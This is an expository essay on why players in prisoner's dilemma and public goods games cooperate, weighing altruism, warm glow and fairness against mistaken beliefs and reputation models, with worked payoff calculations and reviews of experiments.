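# Altruism or mistaken beliefs: why players who are not fully rational can still cooperate

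## The puzzle of cooperation and the two kinds of explanation

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its best-known problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who understand the game and care only about their own payoff should defect, but many people cooperate. There are two broad kinds of explanation. In the first, people care about others and accept a smaller payoff for their sake. In the second, people are selfish but hold false beliefs about the other player, the payoffs, or what their own choice can influence.

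The puzzle dates from the first experiments. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not defect consistently. The mathematician John Nash commented on a draft of their report and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), attributed part of the result to people's inability to reason backwards through a game of a hundred moves, an explanation that does not rely on kindness.

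### The games

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, gave their players these payoffs, with her points first in each cell and his second:

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 800, 800 | 0, 1000 |
| She defects | 1000, 0 | 350, 350 |

Each player's points determine her chance of winning a $1 prize. A player who wants the prize therefore wants the highest expected number of points, whether or not she likes taking risks.

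Suppose he cooperates. She gets 800 by cooperating and 1000 by defecting. Suppose he defects. She gets nothing by cooperating and 350 by defecting. Defection is her dominant strategy, meaning that it earns her more whatever he does. The same holds if she is unsure of him. Let p be the probability, in her eyes, that he cooperates. Cooperating brings her 800p points on average and defecting brings 1000p + 350(1 − p), so the advantage of defecting is

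1000p + 350(1 − p) − 800p = 350 − 150p.

A player gains 350 points by defecting if she is sure the other player will defect, and 200 if she is sure he will cooperate. She gains by defecting whatever she believes he will do. He faces the same choice, so two selfish players both defect and get 350 points each, although they would have got 800 each if both had cooperated.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument about the one-shot dilemma requires each player to know only their own payoffs. It does not need standard game theory's much stronger assumption of common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

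The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally, so each token given returns 0.4 to every member, including the giver. Giving a token therefore leaves the giver 0.6 worse off and the group 0.6 better off. Each member ends with 32 tokens if all four give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. But if one member keeps her 20 while the other three give theirs, she ends with 44 and they end with 24. Giving nothing is the dominant strategy for a selfish player, and the same dilemma arises in any group of n people if the multiplier is between 1 and n. Because players can give part of their endowment, the cooperation rate here is the share they contribute.

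When the game is repeated, a player can answer a defection with another one. Suppose two players play the dilemma in the table ten times, know that there will be ten rounds, and see each other's choice after every round. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation would bring each player 8,000 points, and ten of mutual defection 3,500. Selfish players should still defect in every round, by an argument that starts from the last one. In round ten, there are no later rounds for their choices to affect, so both defect. In round nine, each can work out that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so neither gains by cooperating, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight and each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It requires a last round that both players know of. Without one, selfish players who value the future enough can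 sustain cooperation.

Backward induction demands much more of the players than dominance does. In round nine, a player has to be confident that her opponent will defect in round ten. In round eight, she has to be confident that in round nine he will be confident that she will defect in round ten, and each earlier round adds another layer. A slight doubt at any layer can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. She may be certain that he is rational and still cooperate because she suspects that he doubts her rationality.

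The players must also keep their confidence when events contradict it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with the centipede game, in which two people take turns either to end the game or to let a pot of money grow by £2. Whoever ends it gets £2 more than the other. By backward induction, the first player should stop at once and take £2, although each player would get about £100 if both continued for a hundred rounds. If she continues instead, the second player has seen her do what the argument ruled out, so he has some reason to expect her to do it again. If he does expect this, his best choice is to continue, and if she foresees that, continuing was her best choice too. In practice almost nobody stops at once, and the textbook concludes that this need not be a sign of either altruism or irrationality.

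### How people choose

Many people cooperate even in a one-round game, where none of these subtleties applies and the prediction of defection should be safest. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people each make one choice, for money, with an anonymous partner. Defecting on a cooperator paid $7 and left the cooperator with $1, and mutual defection paid $2 each. Mutual cooperation paid each player $3, $4, $5 or $6, depending on the session. A selfish player should defect in all four versions, but the cooperation rates were 23, 34, 51 and 60 percent, respectively.

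Larger datasets also show that cooperation varies with the payoffs. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The role of payoff parameters for cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 people and found that cooperation increased with the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with over 3,500 participants and found that an index of the risk of cooperating alone best explained differences in cooperation in one-shot games. A selfish player who read the payoffs correctly would not respond to these differences in payoffs, since defection pays more at every value.

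People cooperate more when the reward for mutual cooperation rises, but this doesn't show that they want the cooperative outcome for its own sake. A higher reward also reduces how much a player loses by cooperating mistakenly. In the game that Charness and colleagues used, cooperating against a cooperator costs $4 in the first version and only $1 in the last. Charness and colleagues list several theories that predict the rise in cooperation they found, including simple altruism and magical thinking, in which a player treats her own choice as if it could sway the other's.

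### The assumptions behind the prediction

Results like these count against a set of assumptions taken together, and finding the faulty one takes further work. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, illustrated this with a small bargaining game. A proposer can split a sum equally or offer the responder 10 percent of it. If the responder refuses the small offer, both get nothing. If players care only about their own money, the proposer should offer 10 percent and the responder should accept. Weibull counted five assumptions in that prediction: the responder prefers 10 percent to nothing, the responder acts on that preference, the proposer knows both of these things, the proposer prefers 90 percent to half, and the proposer acts on this knowledge and preference. A proposer who offers half may be fair-minded, or he may want the 90 percent but expect the responder to refuse the small offer.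 That expectation would be reasonable, since many responders do turn down small shares.

For the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game the package has four parts:

- Each player cares only about their own payoff.
- Each has true beliefs about the game: what each choice earns, and what it can and cannot influence.
- Each has true beliefs about the other player: what he wants, what he knows and what he will do.
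- Each makes the choice that their own preferences and beliefs recommend.

Explaining cooperation by altruism means dropping the first of these assumptions and keeping the rest. The table shows what the experimenter pays, which need not be what the player wants. If a player values the other's points as much as her own, she cares about the total, which is 1,600 if both cooperate, 1,000 if one does and 700 if neither does. Cooperating raises the total from 1,000 to 1,600 against a cooperator and from 700 to 1,000 against a defector. Cooperation is now her dominant strategy, by the same reasoning that made defection dominant before. As Weibull stressed, the mathematics of game theory allows such preferences. It requires only that players have preferences over the ways the game can go.

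Altruism is not irrational, at least in the sense economists use. *Epistemic Experiments* (Healy, 2024) defines a rational choice as one that maximises expected utility given the player's own utilities and beliefs. It defines selfishness solely by the player's preferences in the game at hand, so a person may be selfish in one game and generous in another where giving costs less.

A selfish player with a mistaken belief may also be choosing well by her own lights. Imagine that she misreads the table and swaps the 800 and the 1000, so that she thinks mutual cooperation pays best of all. If she is fairly confident that he will cooperate, she should cooperate too, given what she believes. Economists call a false belief about the game itself confusion. Her belief about the other player may be at fault instead. In a repeated game she may overestimate the chance that he will repay cooperation with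 cooperation, and a selfish player who thinks this has a reason to start well. (The reputation model, which Cooper and colleagues set out to test, rests on beliefs of this sort.)

If some people really are altruists, a selfish player who cooperates early to profit from them later is not making a mistake. Her cooperation is selfish and well informed, but it would not have happened without other people's altruism. Both kinds of explanation can therefore apply in the same experiment, and even in the same pair of players.

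Players may also cooperate through decision error. Such a player wants the most points and knows that defecting earns them, but she presses the wrong key or does not think the matter through. When Cooper and colleagues estimated how many of their players were altruists, they allowed each player some chance of acting out of type. In practice, error is hard to distinguish from belief. An altruist who wants to cooperate only with cooperators has a good reason to defect if she has lost faith in the others, but Cooper and colleagues had to count her defection as a mistake because they could not observe her belief. Error is also hard to distinguish from preference. Healy attaches utilities to the payments alone, and concedes that a person who values cooperating as an ethical act will be classified as irrational.

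### Where a false belief has to lie

Trust does not explain why a selfish player would cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, although people often explain cooperation that way. If she is certain that the other player will cooperate, she can expect 800 from cooperating and 1000 from defecting. If she believes he will cooperate with probability p, the expected advantage of defecting is 350 − 150p, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Defecting is therefore her best choice whatever she believes he will do, and whether or not she is right. A false belief can explain her cooperation only if it is about something else or is combined with another factor.

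A player may cooperate because of what she believes about later rounds. Suppose there are two rounds and she believes that the other player will cooperate in the first and then copy whatever she did. If she cooperates and then defects, she expects 800 + 1000 = 1,800 points. If she defects twice, she expects 1000 + 350 = 1,350. Her reason to cooperate depends on how she believes he will respond, and in a single round he has no chance to respond.

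The mistaken belief may be about the payoffs, as with the player who misread the table. A strategy that is dominant under the true payoffs need not be dominant under the payoffs the player believes are correct.

The belief may instead be about a link between the two choices. The formula above uses the same p whether she cooperates or defects. A player who thinks he will probably do whatever she does would use two different probabilities, and in the extreme case she compares 800 for cooperating with 350 for defecting. If the two choose separately and in secret, the belief that her choice can cause his is false. Philosophers remain divided, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, on whether she may still treat her choice as evidence about his when the two think very much alike.

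The remaining possibility combines a false belief about the other player with a preference that is not wholly selfish. Suppose that cooperating gives her a satisfaction worth 300 points, whatever he does. Cooper and colleagues call such a bonus a warm glow. It outweighs the advantage of defecting when 300 > 350 − 150p, or when p is greater than one third. She is then a conditional cooperator, someone who prefers to cooperate if others do and to defect if they do not. If she believes that half of all players cooperate, when only one in five does, she will cooperate, but she would stop if she learned the true figure. She would also stop if she lost the warm glow, even if she expected everyone else to cooperate.

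## Cooperation from concern for others

Economists usually describe an altruist by adding the other player's payoff to her own with a weight w, an idea that Charness and colleagues trace to Francis Edgeworth in 1881:

utility = own payoff + w × other's payoff

A selfish player has a w of 0, and a player who counts the other's points as much as her own has a w of 1. Someone who cares a little about a stranger has a w between 0 and 1, and whether she cooperates depends on the payoffs.

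### How much concern is enough

Take the dilemma with payoffs of 800, 1000, 350 and 0. If he cooperates, she gets a utility of 800 + 800w by cooperating and 1000 by defecting. Cooperation costs her 200 points and brings him 800, so she prefers it if

800w > 200, or w > 0.25.

If he defects, she gets 1000w by cooperating and 350 + 350w by defecting. Now cooperation costs her 350 points and brings him only 650, so she needs

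650w > 350, or w > 0.54.

A player whose w is below 0.25 defects whatever the other player does, so her choices in this game are the same as a selfish player's even if she cares about him. A player whose w is between 0.25 and 0.54 is a conditional cooperator, who cooperates only if she thinks he is likely enough to cooperate. Above 0.54, she cooperates whatever he does. The middle range exists only because, with these payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator lowers her own payoff less and raises his more than cooperating with a defector does, so a player can be a conditional cooperator without any sense of fairness.

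The threshold differs between games. In the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player loses 0.6 for each token she gives, and the other three gain 1.2 in total. An altruist gives if w is above 0.5, regardless of what the others give. She gives all her tokens or none, because the trade-off is the same for each one.

### Warm glow

The same losses from cooperating set the thresholds for a warm glow. A glow worth less than 200 points doesn't change a player's choice, one worth between 200 and 350 makes her a conditional cooperator, and one worth more than 350 makes her an unconditional cooperator.

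In this one game, a player with a w of 0.4 makes the same choices as a player with a glow of 300 points. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing how much the other player gains from their cooperation, without changing how much they give up by cooperating. Only the first player, the altruist, should respond to the change.

Whether a warm glow counts as altruism depends on the player's ultimate aim. If she cooperates to get a pleasant feeling, and would be just as happy to get it in some other way, her motive is self-interested, even though the other player benefits. But people also feel good about helping because they already wanted the other person to do well, in which case the pleasure results from their concern and isn't the goal. An experimenter can't distinguish these motives from choices alone. A player who enjoys helping more when it does more good will respond to the other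 player's gain, so the experimenter will classify her as an altruist whatever her ultimate aim.

The distinction between altruism and a warm glow matters little for the contrast with mistaken beliefs, since a player with either motive can understand the game perfectly and still cooperate. It matters more for predicting what players will do. If a third party promised to make up whatever the other player lost through defection, an altruist would have no reason left to cooperate, but a player with a warm glow would still want to be the one who helped.

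### Fairness and reciprocity

Some people may care less about the other player's payoff than about how it compares with their own. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, a player loses utility for every point by which she is behind the other player, and a smaller amount, β, for every point by which she is ahead. If the other player cooperates and she defects, she is 1000 points ahead, so defecting is worth 1000 − 1000β to her. Cooperating is worth 800, because it creates no inequality, so she cooperates if β is above 0.2. If the other player defects, cooperating would leave her with nothing and 1000 points behind, so she defects too. An inequity-averse player can therefore be a conditional cooperator in this game but never an unconditional one.

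A reciprocal player wants to be kind to people who are kind to her. If repaying the other player's cooperation is worth more than 200 points to her, she cooperates when she expects him to, but she has no such reason when she expects him to defect. As Charness and colleagues explain, Matthew Rabin showed in 1993 that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the one-shot dilemma if both players care enough about kindness. Reciprocity differs from inequity aversion because it depends on the other player's intentions. If a coin toss makes him cooperate, a reciprocal player has no kindness to repay, but an inequity-averse player still dislikes ending up ahead.

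### Does giving rise with the good it does?

Altruism can be tested by checking whether people give more when a gift does more good but costs them the same. People who care about what others receive should give more, but a selfish player who sometimes errs has no reason to, because her mistakes cost her the same amount however much others benefit.

The usual public goods experiment is badly suited to testing this because every player earns the most by giving nothing, so any mistake looks like generosity. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, avoided this problem in an experiment with 48 economics students in Barcelona. Each student had nine tokens per round, and each round the computer drew a new value, between 1 and 20 points, for each token she kept. Each token she gave to the pot earned every member of her group of four, including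 her, 6 points in some rounds and 10 in others. When a kept token was worth less to her than that, even a selfish player should give it, so a player could now make a mistake by keeping a token as well as by giving one.

Palfrey and Prisbrey then estimated each student's cut-off, the token value above which she stopped giving. The median cut-off was exactly that of a player who cares only about her own earnings. Among the other students, generous cut-offs were about as common as spiteful ones, where a player kept tokens even though giving them would have earned her more. Palfrey and Prisbrey concluded that apparent generosity in such experiments comes from random variation in behaviour and a few altruists.

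A companion experiment in California varied the return from giving, V, over a wider range, from 3 to 15 points. An altruist in a group of four should give up a token worth as much as V + 3wV, so the sacrifice she will accept grows with V. A player with a warm glow should give up a token worth as much as V + g, which is above the selfish cut-off by the same amount whatever V is. In an early report, *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (1993), the single cut-off that best fitted everyone's choices was 1.1 times V, compared with 1.0 times V for a selfish player. If altruism explained all of that difference, w would be only about 0.03. The published version, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (1997), rejected altruism as an explanation and found a warm glow that varied between people and was small on average.

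Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave 32 American undergraduates 25 tokens in each of ten versions of the game, all on one set of sheets and with no news of what others had done. A token was worth 5 cents if kept. If given, it returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver and a separately chosen amount to each other member of the group. The average numbers of tokens given were:

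| Cost to the giver per token | Gain to each other member | Groups of two | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2 cents | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 1 cent | 4 cents | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| 1 cent | 6 cents | 11.7 | 14.3 |
| 1 cent | 12 cents | 14.5 | – |
| 3 cents | 2 cents | – | 4.9 |
| 3 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 | 10.5 |

Cost had the largest effect. Altruism predicts this, but so does decision error, since people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. The gain to others also mattered. With the cost fixed at 3 cents, players in groups of four gave twice as much when each of the others gained 6 cents instead of 2. Neither error nor a warm glow would produce that difference. The trend isn't perfectly smooth, though, as the second and third rows show.

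To measure altruism and error together, Goeree and colleagues supposed that a player gives x tokens with probability

P(x) = exp(U(x)/μ) / Σ exp(U(y)/μ),

where the sum runs over every possible gift y from 0 to 25, and U is utility with a weight w on the others' earnings. The number μ measures error. When it is close to zero the player almost always makes her best choice, and when it is very large she chooses nearly at random. The best fit had a w of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01, so the typical player would give up 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. A model with a warm glow instead of altruism fitted worse, and adding a warm glow to the altruism model made no significant difference.

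A weight of 0.10 is small. A player with that weight who never erred would give all her tokens in three of the ten versions and none in the other seven. People actually gave between 5 and 15 tokens on average in every version, so the model relies heavily on error to explain how much they gave, and on altruism to explain why they gave more in some versions than in others. In the dilemma with payoffs of 800 and 1000, the player who never erred would always defect, because cooperating requires a weight of at least 0.25.

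Individual players differed widely from the average, however. Goeree and colleagues also estimated a separate weight for each of the 29 players who gave anything, and these ranged from −0.5 to 0.45. If people carried these weights from one game to the other, the nine players with weights of 0.25 or higher, a little over a quarter of the 32, would be conditional cooperators in the dilemma. Nobody would cooperate unconditionally, because no weight reached 0.54.

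People may also differ in the kind of concern they have for others. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked whether unselfish choices are consistent enough to come from stable preferences, as economists require of rational choice. Goeree and colleagues report that in Andreoni and Miller's token-sharing experiments, about half the players fitted selfish preferences, about a third equalized the two payoffs, and a fifth gave most of the tokens to whoever could redeem them for more.

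The simple weighted sum also fails to explain why players in Goeree and colleagues' experiment gave 7.7 tokens when one other person gained 6 cents from each token, but only 4.9 when three people gained 2 cents each, although the cost and the total gain were the same. The Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion did no better. When Goeree and colleagues fitted it, players seemed to like others being ahead of them, whereas the model assumes they dislike it. By contrast, in *Motives for Giving*, Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two older public goods experiments, looking at how players responded to what others had given. They found support for inequality aversion but little for altruism, warm glow or reciprocity.

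Players who don't understand the game could also respond to others' gains, if they take the changing numbers as hints about what to do. In *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005) found a similar response when the other players were computers. That makes the pattern weaker evidence of altruism, at least where players see many versions of the game side by side.

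### One choice, one version

Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, recruited 308 people online, gave each 10 cents, and let them pass any part of it to a partner who was making the same decision. The experimenters multiplied the transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Each participant saw only one multiplier, so they could not take hints from changes in it. Everyone had first answered questions about the payoffs correctly. Passing on a cent always cost the giver a cent, so only the benefit to the partner varied. An altruist should pass on everything if w, the weight they put on the partner's payoff, is above 1 divided by the multiplier. This threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the multiplier rises from 2 to 10.

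Giving increased with the multiplier. Fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, and the fitted line rises by about 19 percent of the endowment between the lowest multiplier and the highest. Neither a fixed warm glow nor random error can explain this. However, about a fifth of participants gave exactly half whatever the multiplier was, which makes little sense for a simple altruist. When asked why, 24 percent of this group said it was fair, 22 percent were hedging because they didn't know what their partner would do, 16 percent described a compromise between generosity and self-interest, and 15 percent expected their partner to give half too. Capraro and colleagues conclude that these people care about others but apply a rule of thumb instead of working through the payoffs.

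The participants then played a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of 10 cents to give another, with no multiplier. Giving in the two games was strongly correlated (r = 0.56). Almost everyone who gave in the dictator game had cooperated in the dilemma, but many cooperators gave nothing as dictators. Moderate altruism would produce this asymmetry, since someone with a w of 0.5 will pay 1 cent to give a stranger 3 cents, but not to give him 1 cent. The stakes were tiny, and generosity with a few cents may not carry over to larger sums.

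The dilemma that Charness and colleagues used, with a reward for mutual cooperation that went from $3 to $6, looks at first like further support, since cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent. Call the reward x. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 7 − x dollars and brings him x − 1, so an altruist needs

w > (7 − x)/(x − 1),

which falls from 2 when the reward is $3 to 0.2 when it is $6. Cooperating with a defector, however, costs $1 and brings him $5 in every version, so a w above 0.2 is always enough. In the $3 version, a player with a w of 0.3 should cooperate only if she is at least 87 percent sure that the other will defect! A warm glow has the same odd implication, because there cooperation costs $4 against a cooperator and $1 against a defector.

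Players who expected others to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves. Charness and colleagues asked players, after they had chosen, to guess how many others had cooperated. Only one of the 24 who guessed under 10 percent had cooperated, compared with all 12 who guessed 90 percent or more. Inequity aversion and reciprocity both predict this link, and simple altruism does not. Part of the link may also arise because players' choices influenced their guesses, if people assume that others are like them. But expectations rose with the reward even among 199 people who only guessed, so a player's own choice can't fully explain them.

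How much of the increase one can credit to altruism depends on these expectations. An extra dollar of reward was associated with about 12 percentage points more cooperation overall, but about 3 points more among players with the same expectations. Most of the increase therefore accompanied a change in what players expected of each other.

### A case where larger benefits made no difference

Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, ran the public goods version of this test on a larger scale. Their main comparison had 716 participants, some from the British public and others Austrian students, in groups of four. Each participant made one decision in one of three versions of the game. Each token contributed returned 0.4 to every group member in one version and 0.8 in the other two, one of which halved the endowment.

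Contributions were between 40 and 50 percent of the endowment throughout. Doubling the return changed contributions by −0.7 percentage points with the same endowment (95 percent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0) and by 4.7 points with half the endowment (−0.9 to 10.3). Neither change is statistically significant, and the sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 8 points. A second experiment also found no effect, with 640 contributors and 640 people who benefited but could not contribute.

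This is a serious problem for simple altruism. Doubling the return reduces the cost of giving a token from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises the others' total gain from 1.2 to 2.4, so the weight w that a player must place on others' gains in order to give falls from 0.5 to 0.08. Given the individual weights that Goeree and colleagues estimated, 21 of their 32 players would switch from giving nothing to giving everything. When those players faced this change in returns, they raised their giving from 20 to 42 percent of the endowment. Capraro and colleagues changed the ratio of others' gain to own cost by a similar factor and found a clear rise in cooperation.

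Goeree's players saw all the versions together, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Capraro's and Charness's players each saw only one version. Those players had one partner instead of three, however, and people may respond more to a benefit that goes to one person, as the difference between 7.7 and 4.9 tokens suggests. Nobody has tested whether the number of partners accounts for the gap.

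The null result doesn't favour the selfish explanations, either. Decision error and warm glow should both produce more giving when giving costs a third as much. The participants hadn't overlooked the return, since each had to type it in correctly before choosing. Struwe and colleagues suggest that expectations explain the result. Participants who expected others to give more gave more themselves, and doubling the return didn't change what they expected. This is consistent with people wanting to do their share, provided that nearly everyone willing to match the others at a cost of 0.2 per token was already willing to do so at 0.6.

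## Cooperation from mistaken beliefs about the other player

In a repeated dilemma, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate early if she thinks the other player may be someone who repays cooperation, even if she is wrong about him. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) used their reputation model to show that even a slight suspicion of this kind can keep two selfish players cooperating for most of a long game.

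### Two rounds

The same two people play the dilemma twice, with payoffs of 800, 1000, 350 and 0 in each round. She is selfish, and she believes that he is a conditional cooperator with probability r and selfish otherwise. A conditional cooperator cooperates in the first round and copies her first-round move in the second. Selfish players defect in the second round because nothing follows it, so only their first-round choice is in question. Suppose for now that she expects other selfish players to cooperate in the first round, for the same reason she is considering it.

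If she cooperates and then defects, she gets 800 in the first round. In the second she gets 1000 if he is a conditional cooperator and 350 if he is selfish. Her expected total is

800 + 1000r + 350(1 − r) = 1150 + 650r.

If she defects twice, she gets 1000 in the first round. He then defects in the second round whichever type he is, so she gets 350, for a total of 1350. Cooperating first is better if

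650r > 200, or r > 0.31.

In other words, she gives up 200 points for a chance r of gaining 650.

This threshold depends on what she expects of other selfish players. If she thinks they will defect in both rounds, cooperating in the first round is riskier. It gains her 450 points if he is a conditional cooperator (1,800 instead of 1,350) but loses her 350 if he is selfish (350 instead of 700), so she needs r to be above 0.44. If r is between 0.31 and 0.44, selfish players will cooperate in the first round if they expect each other to and defect if they don't, and either expectation will turn out to be right.

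The person she hopes to meet must also be a conditional cooperator. As Cooper and colleagues point out, she has no reason to build a reputation if the cooperative players cooperate whatever she does. She could defect against such a player twice and collect 1000 each time.

In a longer game, a much weaker suspicion is enough. Suppose again that other selfish players always defect. Cooperating in the first round still costs her 350 points if he is selfish. But if he is a conditional cooperator, the two of them can now cooperate until the last round, and she gains 450 points for every round after the first. In a game of T rounds she should therefore try cooperating if

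r > 350/(350 + 450(T − 1)),

which is 44 percent for two rounds but only 8 percent for ten.

Her belief can also grow as they play. Suppose she starts with r at 0.2 and thinks that half of all selfish players will defect in the current round. If he cooperates, Bayes' rule raises her belief to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33,

which is enough to justify cooperating with two rounds to go, if other selfish players do the same. Cooper and colleagues describe an equilibrium of the ten-round game that works like this. Selfish players randomise, more of them defect as the end approaches, and those who are still cooperating look more and more like the real thing. Cooperation falls from round to round even though nobody has learned anything new about the rules or the payoffs.

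### The proof for many rounds

Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets a, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets b, which is less than 0. They also assume that a + b is less than 2, so that taking turns exploiting each other is worse than cooperating. One player (she) is selfish, and both players know it. The other (he) knows whether he is selfish or a Tit-for-Tat player, who cooperates in the first round and then copies her previous move. She thinks he is almost certainly selfish, but gives a small probability d to his being a Tit-for-Tat player.

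Kreps and colleagues prove that every sequential equilibrium contains a limited number of rounds in which anyone defects. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's plan is the best one available from every point in the game onwards, given their beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. These equilibria are very complicated near the end of the game, and Kreps and colleagues don't try to describe one in full.

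1. Once it is common knowledge that he is selfish, backward induction applies. Both defect for the rest of the game and earn 0 from then on.
2. If she defects in one round, he defects in the next. A Tit-for-Tat player does this automatically. A selfish player who cooperated instead would lose points in that round and also give himself away, so he would earn nothing afterwards.
3. She can guarantee herself a minimum. Suppose n rounds remain and she believes with probability q that he is a Tit-for-Tat player. She can cooperate until he defects, and defect from then on. This earns her n against a Tit-for-Tat player and at worst b against a selfish one, so on average she gets at least qn + b. If she defected in the previous round, she must first accept a loss of b to win back his cooperation, and her minimum is q(n − 1) + 2b.
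4. He has a minimum too, because he can pretend to be a Tit-for-Tat player. Her minimum still holds if he does. His total will then be within a − b of hers, since each time she exploits him, the next mismatch between their choices goes his way. So he can expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
5. Now suppose that she has just cooperated and he is tempted to defect. Defecting brings him at most a, and then nothing, because he has exposed himself. Cooperating brings him at least b in this round and q(n − 2) + 3b − a in the later ones. Cooperating is therefore better if

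n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

The length of the game does not appear on the right-hand side. Until the number of remaining rounds falls to this level, a selfish player behaves exactly like a Tit-for-Tat player, so she learns nothing by watching him and q stays at its starting value, d.

During this early phase he is certain to retaliate against any defection, so she loses points each time she defects. In some equilibria she still defects now and then, if that leads to a better ending for her. But the ending has a limited length, so it can make up for only a limited number of early defections. The total number of rounds in which either player defects therefore has a ceiling that depends on a, b and d but not on the length of the game.

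With a = 1.5, b = −1 and d = 0.1, the formula in the fifth step gives (3 + 4 + 0.2)/0.1 = 72 rounds. Including her early defections raises the ceiling for all equilibria to 236 rounds. Kreps and colleagues get a lower figure by excluding any equilibrium if another makes one player better off without making the other worse off. If the players defect early in some equilibrium, both do better in another where they skip that defection and carry on as if it had happened. In the equilibria that are left, neither player defects while more than 1 + 72 = 73 rounds remain. A game of 100 rounds therefore begins with at least 27 rounds of mutual cooperation, and a game of 1,000 rounds with at least 927, even though she thinks it 90 percent likely that he is selfish.

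With these payoffs, the ceiling is 3 + 7/d, so a suspicion d of 1 percent gives 703 rounds. For the dilemma with payoffs of 800, 1000, 350 and 0, rescaled in the same way, the ceiling is 3 + 6/d, or 63 rounds when d is 0.1.

Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are loose. If d is 1, she is sure that she faces a Tit-for-Tat player and should defect only in the last round, but the formula allows for ten rounds of defection. The bound doesn't guarantee or rule out cooperation in the ten-round games that experimenters often use. The 8 percent threshold for ten rounds suggests that selfish players may start cooperating in games far shorter than 73 rounds.

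### When each knows that the other is selfish

So far she has been unsure about him. Kreps and colleagues show that she can be quite sure and the two may still cooperate. They imagine three possible situations:

| Situation | What he is | Does she know what he is? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit-for-Tat player | No |
| 2 | Selfish | No |
| 3 | Selfish | Yes |

He always knows whether he is selfish, but if he is, he can't tell the second situation from the third. Suppose the third is the true one and was overwhelmingly likely from the start. Both players are selfish, and each knows that the other is. But he thinks there is a small chance that she is still unsure whether he is selfish, so he plays Tit-for-Tat until near the end, hoping to deceive her. She isn't deceived, but she does better by acting as if she were, because that keeps him cooperating.

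Kreps and colleagues then add a fourth situation, in which he also knows that she knows. The only remaining doubt is hers, because she isn't sure that he knows that she knows. He imitates a Tit-for-Tat player knowing that she won't be fooled, and she goes along with it because he may not realise that she knows he is imitating one. One can add any number of further layers, and a doubt at the last one still sustains cooperation if the game is long enough.

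The mistake in these cases is very small. In the third situation, neither player is wrong about what the other wants. One player's only mistake is to give a little weight to the possibility that the other is less well informed than she is. If an experimenter asked, both players would say that their partner was selfish, but they would still cooperate.

Doubts about the rules can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that this can happen when the number of rounds is very slightly short of common knowledge, even if nobody has doubts about anyone's character.

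### Doubts about what the other player enjoys

A Tit-for-Tat player is unusual by the usual standards of game theory because he copies the other player's last move even if he is certain that she will now do the opposite. Changing the payoffs of a single round and adding them up over all the rounds can't produce this behaviour. So Kreps and colleagues built a second model, in which the players are uncertain only about those single-round payoffs.

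Each player now believes there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, meaning that he would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit her. In the dilemma with payoffs of 800 and 1000, this would be true of someone who puts a weight of 0.4 on the other player's points, or someone who gets a warm glow worth 300 points. Two selfish players can then cooperate in equilibrium until the last few rounds. If either defects before that, the other takes it as proof of selfishness, and both defect from then on.

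This model supports cooperation less firmly than the Tit-for-Tat model, for two reasons. The first is that each player must be unsure whether the other is selfish. Suppose that he may enjoy mutual cooperation, but everyone knows that she is selfish. She will defect in the last round. He foresees this and defects too, whatever his tastes, because he doesn't want to cooperate with a defector. By backward induction, both then defect in every round. In the Tit-for-Tat model, it can be enough for her to be unsure about him, because a Tit-for-Tat player would cooperate even in the last round if she had cooperated in the round before.

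The other reason is that the players may fail to cooperate even when each has doubts about the other. Suppose each is certain the other enjoys mutual cooperation. Each still wants to cooperate only if the other will, so if both expect defection, both will defect and their expectations will prove correct. Kreps and colleagues suggest that one might favour the cooperative equilibrium because it is better for both players, but they acknowledge that this model also has equilibria without long-run cooperation. The Tit-for-Tat model has no such equilibria if the game is long enough.

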